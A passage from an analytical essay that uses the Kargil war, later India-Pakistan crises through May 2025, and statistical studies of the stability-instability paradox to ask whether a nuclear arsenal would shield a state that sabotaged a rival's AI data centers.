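| Pakistan's move | Infiltrators in Kashmir, then an army offensive in the Akhnur sector | Soldiers posing as militants on the heights near Kargil |
| Nuclear weapons | None on either side | Both sides had tested |
| India's position | New and untried prime minister; army recovering from defeat by China in 1962; Pakistan had more advanced aircraft | Confident government; much stronger forces |
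| India's response | Crossed the cease-fire line, then invaded Pakistani Punjab as far as the outskirts of Lahore | Fought only on its own side of the Line |

India escalated in 1965, when it was weaker, and held back at Kargil, when it was stronger, as one would expect if nuclear weapons made the difference. But these are only two cases, and they differ in other ways. Pakistan's army offensive in 1965 was arguably a bigger threat than its occupation of ridges at Kargil, and may have been harder to stop locally.

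Subrahmanyam had added a third case in 1993, six years before he chaired the inquiry. When Pakistan sent large numbers of trained militants into Kashmir in 1990, he wrote, India dealt with them on its own territory, which he took as a sign that nuclear weapons were already making India cautious. But successive army chiefs and directors of military operations told his committee that using India's conventional superiority had not been a serious option during the previous ten years for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. They cited the army's commitments in Sri Lanka, Punjab, the northeast and Kashmir itself, and sharp cuts in defense spending.

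If the generals were right, Pakistan credited its bomb for Indian restraint that had other causes, and went to Kargil partly because of that mistake. The Kargil Committee thought that Indian secrecy had encouraged the mistake. India's prime ministers had kept the nuclear program secret from most of their colleagues and from the army chiefs, and had said little in public to contradict Pakistani claims that the bomb had deterred India.

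India may instead have stayed on its side of the Line of Control because it could win there. It kept the strike corps ready and moved its fleet, so it could have widened the war if the fighting on the ridges went badly. The timing counts partly against this explanation. The order not to cross the Line was in force when the air strikes began in late May, before India had retaken anything important, and India kept it through about three weeks of costly assaults, some of which failed. But India never had to decide what to do if it could not dislodge the intruders. If they had still been on the ridges when the snow returned, Vajpayee would have had to accept a new Line of Control or attack somewhere else, and nobody can be sure which he would have chosen.

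Nuclear weapons probably helped keep the war local. Kapur, drawing partly on his interview with Malik, the former army chief, says fear of a nuclear response explains India's caution "at least in part". Ganguly adds that India's leaders noticed Ahmed's threat and, after the war, began working on ways to answer a conventional attack without risking a nuclear one.

Pakistan gained very little from this protection. Its nuclear weapons kept Indian troops out of Pakistan but did not protect the men on the ridges. India attacked those men with several times as many battalions as it had in the area at the start. Pakistan lost hundreds of soldiers and all the ground it had taken. It was isolated abroad, and the quarrel between Sharif and the army over the war contributed to the coup that brought Musharraf to power in October 1999. Even so, Tellis and colleagues found that many influential Pakistanis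 regarded Kargil as a victory that their side had failed to hold on to.

### Reports of nuclear preparations

Several Pakistani leaders and officials made veiled nuclear threats during the war. On the Indian side, the Kargil Committee found nothing comparable except one newspaper editorial. The committee concluded that Pakistan had failed to turn Kargil into a nuclear crisis because India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control and so gave Pakistan no grounds for escalation. But it noted that some foreign observers thought the war had come close to a nuclear crisis.

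The most serious allegation is that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. Bruce Riedel, a White House official who took notes at Blair House, wrote in 2002 that the United States had evidence of this. By his account, Clinton confronted Sharif about the preparations, and Sharif denied having ordered them. Musharraf rejected the story in his 2006 memoir and wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999. The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa has reported that India also raised the readiness of its own weapons during the war.

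Musharraf had good reason to deny the charge, and Ganguly calls his memoir "self-exculpatory and disingenuous" in its treatment of Kargil. Riedel was in the room, but his account depends on intelligence that outsiders can't check. If Riedel was right, the preparations came when Pakistan was already losing, so they look more like an attempt to limit a defeat than part of the original plan. If Musharraf was right, Pakistan may have deterred a larger war with weapons that it could not yet use. A government that can't be sure of stopping a nuclear attack has to be cautious even if it suspects that the other side's arsenal is crude or unready. During an earlier crisis in 1990, the Indian prime minister asked his air force chief whether India could intercept Pakistani aircraft carrying nuclear bombs, and the chief said he could not guarantee it.

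### What carries over to sabotage

Pakistan's denials helped confuse India in the first weeks, but they also limited what Pakistan could threaten once its role was known. A government that insists the soldiers on a ridge aren't its own can hardly threaten nuclear war to protect them. Ahmed's threat applied to Pakistan's own territory, which India was careful not to enter. A state that denied burning down a data center should expect similar confusion at first, but would find it hard to use its nuclear arsenal to protect the agents who did it.

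Pakistani denials continued after they could no longer hide the army's role. By then India had diaries, prisoners and telephone intercepts. Tellis and colleagues found that retired Pakistani officers and diplomats repeated the official story in newspapers but spoke frankly about the army's role in confidential interviews. A cyberattack might stay deniable for longer than an infantry operation because it involves no soldiers who could be captured, but an arsonist or a bribed employee could be caught and questioned.

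The comparison with AI sabotage is weaker when it comes to limited aims. Pakistan took a thin strip of almost uninhabited mountain and evidently thought it small enough to be safe. The Kargil Committee refused to call the result a minor skirmish, because a new Line of Control would have had political consequences far beyond the ground itself. Similarly, a state lagging in AI might see a ruined cooling plant as a few weeks of inconvenience for a rich company, while its rival might see an attack on the technology it expects to decide the balance of power.

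Sabotage would work better as a fait accompli than the Kargil incursion did. To succeed, Pakistan needed several more weeks of secrecy and then a ceasefire, and it had to keep carrying food and ammunition to men whom India could shell and starve. A saboteur has no troops to supply afterward and no captured territory that a mediator could make it return.

India could undo Pakistan's gain by fighting on its own soil, which made restraint much easier to accept. No counterattack will recover the months of AI development lost with a wrecked data center. To punish the attacker, the victim's government has to act against targets in the attacker's country, its networks or its interests abroad, which is closer to the step that India avoided in 1999. Fear of nuclear escalation might then protect a saboteur better than it protected Pakistan. But if India held back partly because it could win without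 crossing the Line of Control, a government with no such option might be less willing to hold back.

The Kargil Committee considered whether India should guard all the gaps along the 168-kilometer stretch of ridges where the intrusion had happened, and decided that this would waste troops on land of no strategic value. It preferred better surveillance and a declared policy of swiftly punishing violations of the Line of Control. An AI power with thousands of transformers, cables and suppliers to protect would face a similar choice, and its threat of punishment would have to be credible against a nuclear-armed state that denied responsibility.

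## Did the shield hold in later India-Pakistan crises?

The crises after Kargil began with attacks by militants, whom India called agents of the Pakistani state and Pakistan disowned. These crises resemble sabotage more closely than Kargil did in that the attackers held no ground for India to retake, so India had to decide whether to punish Pakistan, how hard, and on what evidence. In 2002 it massed half a million troops but did not attack, while in 2025 it fired cruise missiles deep into Pakistan.

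| Crisis | Trigger | Evidence of a Pakistani state role | India's military response | Nuclear signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 standoff | Gunmen attacked parliament; others later killed 32 people at an army camp | India blamed two groups that Pakistan had backed | Mobilized 500,000 troops but did not attack | A Pakistani general named grounds for nuclear use |
| Mumbai, 2008 | Gunmen killed more than 160 people | India handed over evidence against a Pakistan-based group | None | Little or none |
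| Uri, 2016 | Militants killed 19 soldiers | India blamed a Pakistan-based group; Pakistan denied involvement | Raids just across the Line of Control | Pakistan's defense minister alluded to short-range nuclear weapons |
| Balakot, 2019 | A bombing killed 40 paramilitary police | India blamed a Pakistan-based group; Pakistan denied involvement | Air strike on one site inside Pakistan | India reportedly deployed a nuclear submarine |
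| May 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam | India released little evidence; Pakistan alleged a false flag | Struck nine sites, then at least 11 military ones | Pakistan's military announced a nuclear command meeting, which a minister denied |

### From the parliament attack to Mumbai

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament while it was in session and killed several security staff. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, militant groups that Pakistan had backed, and moved its troops to the border and the Line of Control. Pakistan did the same, and about a million soldiers faced one another. India demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 wanted men, close training camps and keep militants out of Indian Kashmir. If Pakistan refused, India planned to hit the camps and seize ground in Pakistani Kashmir. In January 2002 Musharraf, by then Pakistan's president, banned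 both groups and promised on television to stop militants from using Pakistani territory to foment terrorism in Kashmir.

The crisis escalated again on 14 May, when terrorists killed 32 people at an army camp at Kaluchak, most of them soldiers' wives and children. India now planned to send three strike corps into Pakistan's Thar Desert. Before they moved, Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, got Musharraf to promise a permanent end to infiltration. The troops began going home in October.

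The Indian leaders whom Kapur interviewed, including Vajpayee, said they had not attacked because the mobilization had worked. They had a motive to call it a success, having ordered the largest deployment in the history of the rivalry, and Pakistan never handed over the 20 men. Kapur also cites India's loss of surprise and its reluctance to anger the United States, which needed Pakistan for its war in Afghanistan. He thinks nuclear danger played little part in January and some part in June.

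Pakistan's arsenal had a clearer effect on India's plans. V. K. Sood, a former vice chief of the Indian army, told Kapur that India could have cut Pakistan in two with conventional forces, but "Pakistan would use nuclear weapons in that scenario." Indian planners therefore aimed mainly to draw Pakistani units into battle and destroy them, and treated taking territory as secondary. Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear planning, had listed the loss of a large part of the country's territory as one ground for using nuclear weapons. India still planned a very large war after Pakistan's nuclear cover had ruled out the biggest one.

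Kapur claims only that Pakistan's government had nurtured the groups responsible for the two attacks under nuclear cover, not that it ordered either one. By 2008 such groups were also attacking Pakistani officials and soldiers. A state that relies on proxies may therefore be held responsible for attacks it did not choose.

Kapur wrote in 2008 that another attack as provocative as the one on India's parliament might well bring a major Indian military response despite Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. That November, gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai, but India did not strike. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026) reports India's account that it gave Pakistan evidence that Lashkar-e-Taiba was responsible and that the attackers were Pakistani nationals, and that Pakistan took no meaningful action.

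Of the five crises, Mumbai looks most like a case of nuclear cover, because India held off despite good evidence and a terrible provocation. But India had also shown restraint after the bombings in Delhi in 2005 and on Mumbai's trains in 2006, which together killed about 240 people. Kapur attributed that earlier restraint to a government that wanted economic growth more than a fight with Pakistan, and to attacks that Indians found less insulting than an assault on their parliament. The economic motive could also explain India's restraint in 2008. India also still lacked a limited attack that it could carry out quickly.

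### Cold Start and Pakistan's short-range missile

Many Indian officers blamed the failure of 2002 on the army's slow mobilization. The army kept its strike corps deep inside the country and needed several weeks to launch a large offensive. That gave Pakistan time to prepare its defenses and Washington time to talk India's politicians out of attacking.

Their remedy was a doctrine that became known as Cold Start. Within 72 to 96 hours of an order, three to five division-sized battle groups would push 20 to 80 kilometers into Pakistan along the length of the border. They would damage Pakistan's army and hold a long, shallow strip of land to bargain with after a ceasefire. Vijay Oberoi, a retired general who helped develop the idea, told Kapur that India could now move "before world opinion comes down on political leaders".

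With Cold Start, India wanted to take enough land to hurt Pakistan but too little to provoke a nuclear strike. Pakistan had reasoned in much the same way at Kargil. Cold Start would have given India an option between restraint and a war that threatened Pakistan's survival.

Pakistani officers objected that the doctrine would make nuclear use more likely. Brigadier Khawar Hanif, then Pakistan's defense attaché in Washington, told Kapur in 2007 that the wider the conventional gap grew, the lower the nuclear threshold would be. Pakistan later developed the Nasr, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, and first tested it in 2011. Safehouse Briefing (2026), in *On the Horizon*, says the missile is meant to warn India that even a limited campaign could bring nuclear danger early. The Nasr is part of a posture Pakistan calls full-spectrum deterrence, which aims to make India doubt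 that any conflict can stay limited.

Pakistan built the Nasr missile to restore the cover that Cold Start threatened to remove. If Pakistan might use a nuclear weapon against tanks 30 kilometers inside its border, India can no longer treat a shallow attack as safe. The United States had a similar aim with its short-range nuclear weapons in Europe. Pakistan's threat has the same weakness, because Pakistan would be using nuclear weapons over a strip of land, possibly on its own soil, against an enemy that could destroy it in return.

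Indian strategists were unimpressed by Pakistan's nuclear threat even before the Nasr existed. Arun Sahgal, one of the thinkers behind Cold Start, expected the doctrine to lower Pakistan's nuclear threshold but told Kapur, "We don't think Pakistan will cross the nuclear Rubicon." Others were reportedly preparing to keep fighting through battlefield nuclear strikes. A senior American defense official who knew the doctrine told Kapur that nobody could calibrate a war so finely.

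The Nasr is also limited because it threatens armored columns, which India has not sent into Pakistan since both countries tested nuclear weapons. Since 2016, India has attacked with raiding parties, aircraft, artillery, drones and missiles, which present very few targets for a battlefield nuclear weapon.

### Uri, Balakot and the widening response

In September 2016 militants killed 19 Indian soldiers at a base at Uri, in Kashmir. India sent troops across the Line of Control to raid what it called launch pads for infiltrators. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, which spared it from having to retaliate. In February 2019 a bomber killed 40 paramilitary police at Pulwama, and Indian jets attacked a site near Balakot, in Pakistan itself. Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. It soon returned him, and the fighting stopped.

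An Indian commentator hostile to Pakistan argues in Mangalorean's *Op Sindoor anniversary* that nuclear cover appeared to work in both 2016 and 2019. The 2016 raids stayed in disputed territory, the 2019 air strike hit a single target in a fairly isolated area, and each time other governments quickly pressed for calm. But both responses went beyond anything India had done at Kargil. Pearls and Irritations' *India–Pakistan conflict tests the limits of nuclear deterrence* describes a tacit threshold that kept official military responses, though not terrorist attacks, inside Kashmir. India crossed that threshold with the 2019 strike at Balakot and suffered no nuclear consequence.

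Pakistan's air force may have done as much as its nuclear weapons to end the 2019 exchange. The loss of a jet and the capture of its pilot embarrassed India, and the pilot's return gave the Indian government a reason to stop.

### The four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-held Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen singled out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring it and suspended the Indus Waters Treaty. Pakistan called the attack a false flag operation, staged or exploited by India to justify war, and offered to join a neutral investigation. India refused. Former Indian officials told McClafferty that the failed cooperation after Mumbai had made them distrust such offers.

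In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs the fighting and warns that disinformation on both sides left much of it uncertain. Early on 7 May 2025, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Five were in Pakistani Kashmir and four were in Pakistan's Punjab province, including sites in the towns of Muridke and Bahawalpur. India had not attacked so far into Punjab since 1971. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, while India claimed they killed more than 100 terrorists. Clary doubts that many terrorists were at the sites, since Pakistan had had two weeks' warning.

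India deliberately avoided Pakistani military targets that night, including air defenses, and Clary thinks this may have contributed to its aircraft losses. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets, and Clary finds supporting evidence for up to four. India was still accepting military disadvantages to keep a conflict small, as it had at Kargil.

Over the next two nights Pakistan apparently sent waves of drones at Indian targets, and India hit air defense radars in reply. India was trying to show restraint by responding in the same domain and with the same intensity. But Pakistan denied launching the drones, so its own public saw the Indian reply as a fresh attack. When a state strikes in secret and denies it, its public can mistake a restrained reply for an unprovoked attack.

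On the night of 9–10 May India struck at least 11 military sites, including the Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad to wake people there. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, though Clary found no images showing meaningful damage. The two armies agreed to a ceasefire by telephone on the afternoon of 10 May. Fewer than 200 people had died, perhaps most of them near the Line of Control, where the armies shelled each other's positions and villages. No ground troops fought along the border south of Kashmir, and Clary found no evidence that a crewed aircraft from either side entered the other's airspace.

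Nuclear threats were fewer than in many earlier crises. The Indian army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, said that nuclear weapons never came up in the calls between the two militaries, according to Indian Defense News' *SIPRI Alerts* (2026). On 8 May Vice President J. D. Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", but a day later, after American officials had seen intelligence that alarmed them, he phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. Early on 10 May Reuters, citing Pakistan's military, reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear arsenal. About three hours later Pakistan's defense minister said that no meeting was scheduled. Clary thinks the announcement may have prompted the call in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio got Pakistan's army chief to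 agree to seek a ceasefire.

If so, Pakistan's arsenal helped end the fighting by frightening Washington, much as the planners of Kargil had hoped. The United States also offered to help start talks, which was a gain for Pakistan because India insists on settling Kashmir without outsiders. India denied agreeing to anything beyond a ceasefire.

A state that sabotaged American AI infrastructure could hardly count on outside mediation to rescue it. Clary says other governments that tried to mediate in May 2025 were less effective than the United States. If the United States were the victim, no government with similar influence would be available to mediate.

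### What the two sides concluded

Modi declared on 12 May that India "will not tolerate nuclear blackmail". He promised to answer any terrorist attack on India's own terms and said India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. By India's account, it had shown it could punish Pakistan severely with conventional weapons while staying below the nuclear threshold.

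Pakistan rejects nearly all of this. It says the crisis began on 7 May, when India attacked it without proof, as it says India also did at Balakot in 2019. A week after the ceasefire, its foreign ministry said that Pakistan's counterstrikes had strengthened its deterrent and dispelled "any illusion of India's conventional superiority". Pakistani analysts add that India made no significant military gain, and they conclude that deterrence held.

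McClafferty explains that most Pakistani experts also dispute the way foreigners apply the stability-instability paradox to Pakistan. These experts say the nuclear arsenal exists to stop India from using conventional force at all, by making any attack dangerous. They do not think it leaves the two countries free to fight below the nuclear level.

The public evidence does not settle whether Pakistan was involved in the Pahalgam attack. If it was not, the May 2025 conflict is poor evidence about attackers who rely on nuclear weapons to deter retaliation. It would instead be good evidence about a nuclear power, India, starting a limited fight and relying on the other side not to escalate. In either case, a nuclear-armed state came under heavy conventional attack from another and did not use its nuclear weapons.

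McClafferty, a researcher at the British think tank BASIC, interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former soldiers from India and Pakistan. She concludes that both governments thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, and that this confidence encouraged them to take larger conventional risks. She describes this as the stability-instability paradox at a higher level of violence. She also found that Indians and Pakistanis disagreed over how weak the incentives for nuclear first use had been.

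Her explanation is closer to Snyder and Jervis's than to Kapur's. If India no longer fears nuclear war, at least over missile strikes, Pakistan has lost the protection that Kapur described.

According to War on the Rocks, Pakistan is also building up conventional rockets and cruise missiles, some with a range of up to 700 kilometers, so that it can hit Indian bases without raising the nuclear threshold. It would need these weapons less if it trusted its nuclear weapons to prevent Indian strikes.

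### Did repetition wear the cover out?

Pakistan's nuclear cover shrank but did not disappear. India moved from no attack in 2002 and 2008 to raids, then to one air strike, then to four days of strikes across Pakistan. The size of the provocation explains little about India's response. More people died in Mumbai in 2008 than at Uri, Pulwama and Pahalgam combined, yet India did not use force after Mumbai.

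India's experience could explain more of its growing willingness to take risks. Each time it crossed a line and Pakistan did not use a nuclear weapon, its leaders had less reason to fear crossing the next. The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* describes Schelling's slope as covered in thick fog, where a state can find out how steep the ground is only by taking another step. But the stakes rose with each of India's steps, and its fear of Pakistan's arsenal may have fallen faster than the danger.

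All three Indian attacks happened under Modi, and India's earlier restraint came under other prime ministers, so the change of leader might account for much of the pattern. India also had better weapons. It received its first French Rafale fighters only in 2020, and in 2025 both countries used weapons that neither had owned in 2019. A government needs less courage to attack when it can hit a building 100 kilometers away without risking a pilot over enemy territory. There are too few cases to separate the effects of the leader, the weapons and the repetition.

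In every crisis since the two countries tested nuclear weapons, India has stopped short of trying to take a large piece of Pakistan or threaten its survival. Cold Start's battle groups have never crossed the border. Pakistan's nuclear arsenal seems to protect it well against invasion but poorly against missiles.

Pakistan may try to restore its nuclear shield. Safehouse Briefing expects it to conclude that deterrence works only if India sees the nuclear threshold as close, which would favor weapons designed for early use. Dawn's *Strategic sanity* reports a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that India now has 12 nuclear warheads deployed on a submarine. Pakistani strategists suspect that India wants to get around full-spectrum deterrence. If Pakistan cannot find those warheads, it would be less likely to survive using nuclear weapons first, so its threat to do so would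 be less credible. In Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be 'more dangerous', analysts warn*, Elizabeth Threlkeld of the Stimson Center expects deeper strikes and shorter timelines in the next conflict, with less pressure for deliberate nuclear use but more risk of inadvertent escalation.

### What this means for a second act of sabotage

A lagging state that wanted to hold back a rival's AI program would probably need to attack more than once, because the rival can rebuild. Pakistan's experience suggests that the attacker's nuclear weapons would deter retaliation less with each attack.

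Attribution gets easier with repeated attacks. India released little evidence linking Pakistan to the Pahalgam attackers, but most foreign governments accepted the accusation because, as Stimson Center fellow Clary notes, Pakistan had a long record of backing such groups. After a first substation is wrecked, the victim might still have to search for proof. After a third, its allies might accept an accusation with little evidence, and the saboteur could be blamed for a fire it did not set.

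The victim also gets time to prepare. India spent years after 2002 looking for a response between doing nothing and fighting a major war. A government whose data centers had been attacked would do the same.

The earlier worked example, in which one act of sabotage was worth 50 on average to the attacker, shows how quickly this could add up. Suppose that the chance of identifying the attacker rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for a second attack and 0.9 for a third, and that the attacker's loss from limited retaliation rises from 30 to 60 and then 90. These new figures are also invented.

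| Attack | Chance of identification | Cost of limited retaliation | Expected cost | Left for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 32 |
| Second | 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 2 |
| Third | 0.9 | 90 | 81 | −31 |

The second attack is barely worthwhile, and only if its chance of causing nuclear war is below 0.02 percent. The third cancels nearly all the gains from the first two, even though the arsenal still deters unrestricted retaliation.

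A faster pace could make the shield stronger or weaker in an AI race. India's responses hardened over more than two decades, with years between crises. A state that feared losing the race might attack several times in a few months, before its victim had worked out a response or acquired the means to carry one out. But the United States and China already have many of the missiles and cyber units that India had to build up or buy, so either could retaliate without years of restraint first. They might also see a rapid series of attacks as the opening of a war.

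## Do nuclear-armed states start more low-level conflicts?

India and Pakistan are a single rivalry, so political scientists have also looked for the paradox in the conflict records of nearly every country. They disagree about whether the records show it. The best-known study supporting the paradox contained a large computational error, and later results depend heavily on which states researchers compare and what they count as a conflict.

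Most of this research uses the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset from the academic Correlates of War project. A militarized dispute is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers divide the record into pair-years, such as India and Pakistan in 1999 or Tanzania and Turkey in 1999. They then check whether disputes are more common when both states have nuclear weapons, after allowing for factors such as distance, alliances and trade.

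### Rauchhaus's result and the reanalysis

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely. When both had them, the odds of war dropped steeply, but the two states took more risks in lower-intensity disputes. Rauchhaus concluded that the stability-instability paradox exists.

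Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reran Rauchhaus's analysis with his data and code. His estimate implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2013) traced this figure to a computational error that had inflated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they used methods they considered more appropriate and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less belligerent at low levels of conflict.

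The result for small conflicts changed because Bell and Miller accounted for how often each pair of states had clashed before both had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan were fighting over Kashmir in 1947. Ignoring this history makes nuclear weapons look like the cause of hostility that came before them and perhaps led the two countries to build them. Bell and Miller also pointed out that nuclear-armed states have other reasons to avoid war with one another. Most are far apart, and a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous anyway.

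"Not significantly" means that chance could have produced a difference as large as the one observed, which is a weaker claim than "not at all". There are so few pairs of nuclear-armed states that a moderate effect could go undetected.

### Why a few wars can't settle it

In *No paradox here?*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) scored every pair of states in each year from 1954 to 2010 on a scale from 0, for no dispute, to 6, for the most violent wars. More than 99 percent of the scores were zero.

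| Pair of states | Pair-years | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 21 | 3.54 |
| United States–China | 47 | 1.09 |
| United States–Soviet Union/Russia | 57 | 1.00 |
| United States–Pakistan | 21 | 0.93 |
| Soviet Union/Russia–China | 47 | 0.80 |
| All 44 pairs with two nuclear states | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| All pairs with one nuclear state | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| All pairs with no nuclear state | 513,622 | 0.01 |

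Of the 44 nuclear-armed pairs, 25 had no disputes, and some of these, such as Britain and France, were never likely to fight. Multiplying each average by its number of years shows that the five most hostile pairs produced about 85 percent of the conflict among nuclear-armed states, in 17 percent of the pair-years. Statistical findings about nuclear-armed pairs, including their high average compared with the others, therefore mostly reflect those five relationships.

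The problem is worse for wars. Nuclear powers have fought one war against each other, at Kargil, or two if the 1969 border fighting between China and the Soviet Union counts. If a dataset contains no wars between nuclear-armed states, an ordinary regression can't produce a sensible estimate. The best-fitting estimate is infinitely large, so the software stops at some enormous value. Statisticians call this separation, and a figure in the millions is a typical sign of it.

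A single war can change the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that similar rivals without nuclear weapons fight a war once in every 400 pair-years. Their expected number of wars in 1,115 pair-years would be about 2.8. If wars occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^−2.8, or about 6 percent, so a record with no wars would suggest that nuclear weapons help prevent them. The chance of seeing at most one is about 23 percent, so if the record included one war, luck would remain a plausible explanation.

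### How the data record Kargil

That one war is Kargil, which the dataset codes oddly, as Steve Miller (not Bell's co-author) explains in *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets*. In the Correlates of War data, the dispute starts in 1993, because the coders treated Kargil as the last stage of a long series of clashes. A few dozen people died between 1993 and 1996. The minimum estimate for 1999 is 352 deaths across both armies, which is lower than the Kargil Committee's count of Indian dead alone. The dispute counts as a war only because the total over the years reached about 1,000, and even then only for Pakistan.

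These choices affect the results. Many studies count only new disputes, which places Kargil in 1993, five years before the nuclear tests. A researcher who dates Pakistan's nuclear status from 1990 would count the dispute as starting in the nuclear period, but one who dates it from the 1998 tests would not. Studies that use a single summary score for each dispute can also give Kargil the same score as the Iran–Iraq War.

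Bailo and Goldsmith's scores have a similar quirk. Their top category for deaths begins at 1,000, so Kargil falls in the same category as the India–Pakistan wars of 1965 and 1971, which killed more people. The scores are also five-year averages, and because the earlier wars followed quieter years, the period around Kargil comes out as more violent than either. By contrast, the fighting of May 2025 would fall well short of the usual threshold for war.

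Other statistical findings about nuclear crises have proved just as fragile. Matthew Kroenig found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal tends to win a crisis between two nuclear powers. In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) corrected errors in his data and showed that this result depended heavily on how he coded the cases.

### Do weaker states use arsenals as shields?

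Bell and Miller also tested an idea close to nuclear cover. If states use their arsenals as shields, a state that acquires the bomb should start conflicts with stronger opponents that had previously deterred it. They found little sign of this. Nuclear-armed states did get into more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear states, but mostly with ones they had not fought before. Bell and Miller attribute this to nuclear-armed states widening their interests and so running into new opponents. They suggested that a nuclear-armed Iran would be more likely to quarrel with new adversaries in the Gulf or the wider Middle East than to become bolder toward Israel, the United States or old enemies such as Iraq.

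This counts against the hypothesis about AI sabotage, though not decisively. The stronger opponents in this test had only conventional weapons, whereas a state that attacked American or Chinese data centers would be attacking a nuclear power. The other finding, that nuclear-armed pairs are no more belligerent at low levels than they were before, is the relevant one for that situation. Both findings are averages, and Pakistan could be an exception.

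Even the increase in conflicts with non-nuclear states is in dispute. Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that nuclear-armed states are on average no more likely than others to start militarized disputes. The article behind that summary, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, attributes the difference from earlier findings partly to their use of pooled regressions, which treat a difference between two pairs of countries as if it were a change within one pair over time. If quarrelsome states are also the ones that build bombs, this method wrongly attributes their disputes to the bombs.

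Suh found instead that nuclear-armed states were less likely to be the target of a dispute. Suh suggests this may be because a nuclear threat is more believable from a state defending its own territory than from one trying to take another state's. The owner of a data center would have that advantage over a saboteur.

In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that the opponents of nuclear-armed states held back from violence. This offers some support for the other half of the hypothesis, the victim's restraint. A nuclear-armed saboteur might therefore find its victim cautious. But they also found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises happened. If a victim's caution were enough to invite attacks, crises involving nuclear-armed states should have been more common.

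### What else an arsenal can change

Debates about whether nuclear weapons make states bolder tend to lump several kinds of behavior together. *Beyond Emboldenment* (Bell 2015) separates six ways they can change a state's foreign policy. The right-hand column applies each one to a contest over AI.

| Behavior | Meaning | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Pursuing existing disputes more belligerently | Sabotaging an old rival's data centers |
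| Expansion | Widening its goals, often with new allies or adversaries | Seeking control over chip suppliers in a new region |
| Independence | Acting against an ally's wishes | Attacking after an ally has advised against it |
| Bolstering | Strengthening an ally | Extending protection to an ally's chip factories |
| Steadfastness | Backing down less readily | Retaliating for sabotage despite threats |
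| Compromise | Accepting less in an existing dispute | Living with a rival's lead |

A lagging state that trusts its nuclear arsenal to keep it safe, even from a rival with better AI, may accept being second. The weapons that would protect it if it sabotaged the rival may therefore also make sabotage less necessary.

Bell's categories overlap. A reply, *The Effects of Acquiring Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the five categories other than aggression are very hard to tell apart from it in practice. Britain is a main example of bolstering, but the reply argues that Bell's own evidence shows nuclear weapons led Britain to authorize aggression for limited aims. A single attack on a chip supplier could fit two or three rows of the table equally well.

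Bell has since argued that the behaviors a state adopts depend on its circumstances, and he expects aggression mainly from states that face a serious territorial threat or are already at war. This fits Pakistan better than the United States or China. His theory also concerns what happens when a state acquires the bomb, which the United States, the Soviet Union and China had all done by 1964. Falling behind in AI would give an established nuclear power a new reason to take risks, and comparing states before and after their first bomb can't measure that effect.

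### Comparing rivals with rivals

Bailo and Goldsmith object that Rauchhaus, like Bell and Miller, compared nuclear-armed pairs of states with every other pair in the world, which gives Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. They also think scholars chose the American-Soviet and India-Pakistan rivalries for case studies because those two seemed to fit the theory.

Their alternative, synthetic control, compares a real rivalry with an artificial one. For India and Pakistan, they blended the records of other hostile pairs, mainly Egypt–Israel and Greece–Turkey, with weights that made the blend resemble the real rivalry before 1990, when they judge that Pakistan became a nuclear power. They then used the blend to estimate how much India and Pakistan would have fought if Pakistan had never got the bomb.

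After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan rose sharply while the estimate hardly changed, as the paradox predicts. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the estimate after 1988, the year Bailo and Goldsmith give for India's acquisition of nuclear weapons. Conflict between the United States and North Korea was lower than the estimate after 2006, although North Korea, like Pakistan, is the weaker side and has more at stake. Bailo and Goldsmith had expected the U.S.-North Korea and India-Pakistan rivalries to follow the same pattern, as had Robert Powell, whose model of brinkmanship they were testing.

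The North Korean result covers only four years, from 2007 to 2010. The Pakistani result relies on a synthetic comparison, which can't separate the effect of the bomb from the other changes around 1990 that Ganguly pointed to.

The rivalries that matter most for AI lack enough pre-nuclear history for the method, so Bailo and Goldsmith plotted conflict in them over time instead. Conflict between the United States and China, and between the United States and the Soviet Union, rose when only the Americans had the bomb. It did not clearly jump again in either pair once both sides had it, and both pairs later became much calmer. Conflict between China and the Soviet Union increased after China's first test in 1964, then subsided after about two decades.

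### What dispute data leave out

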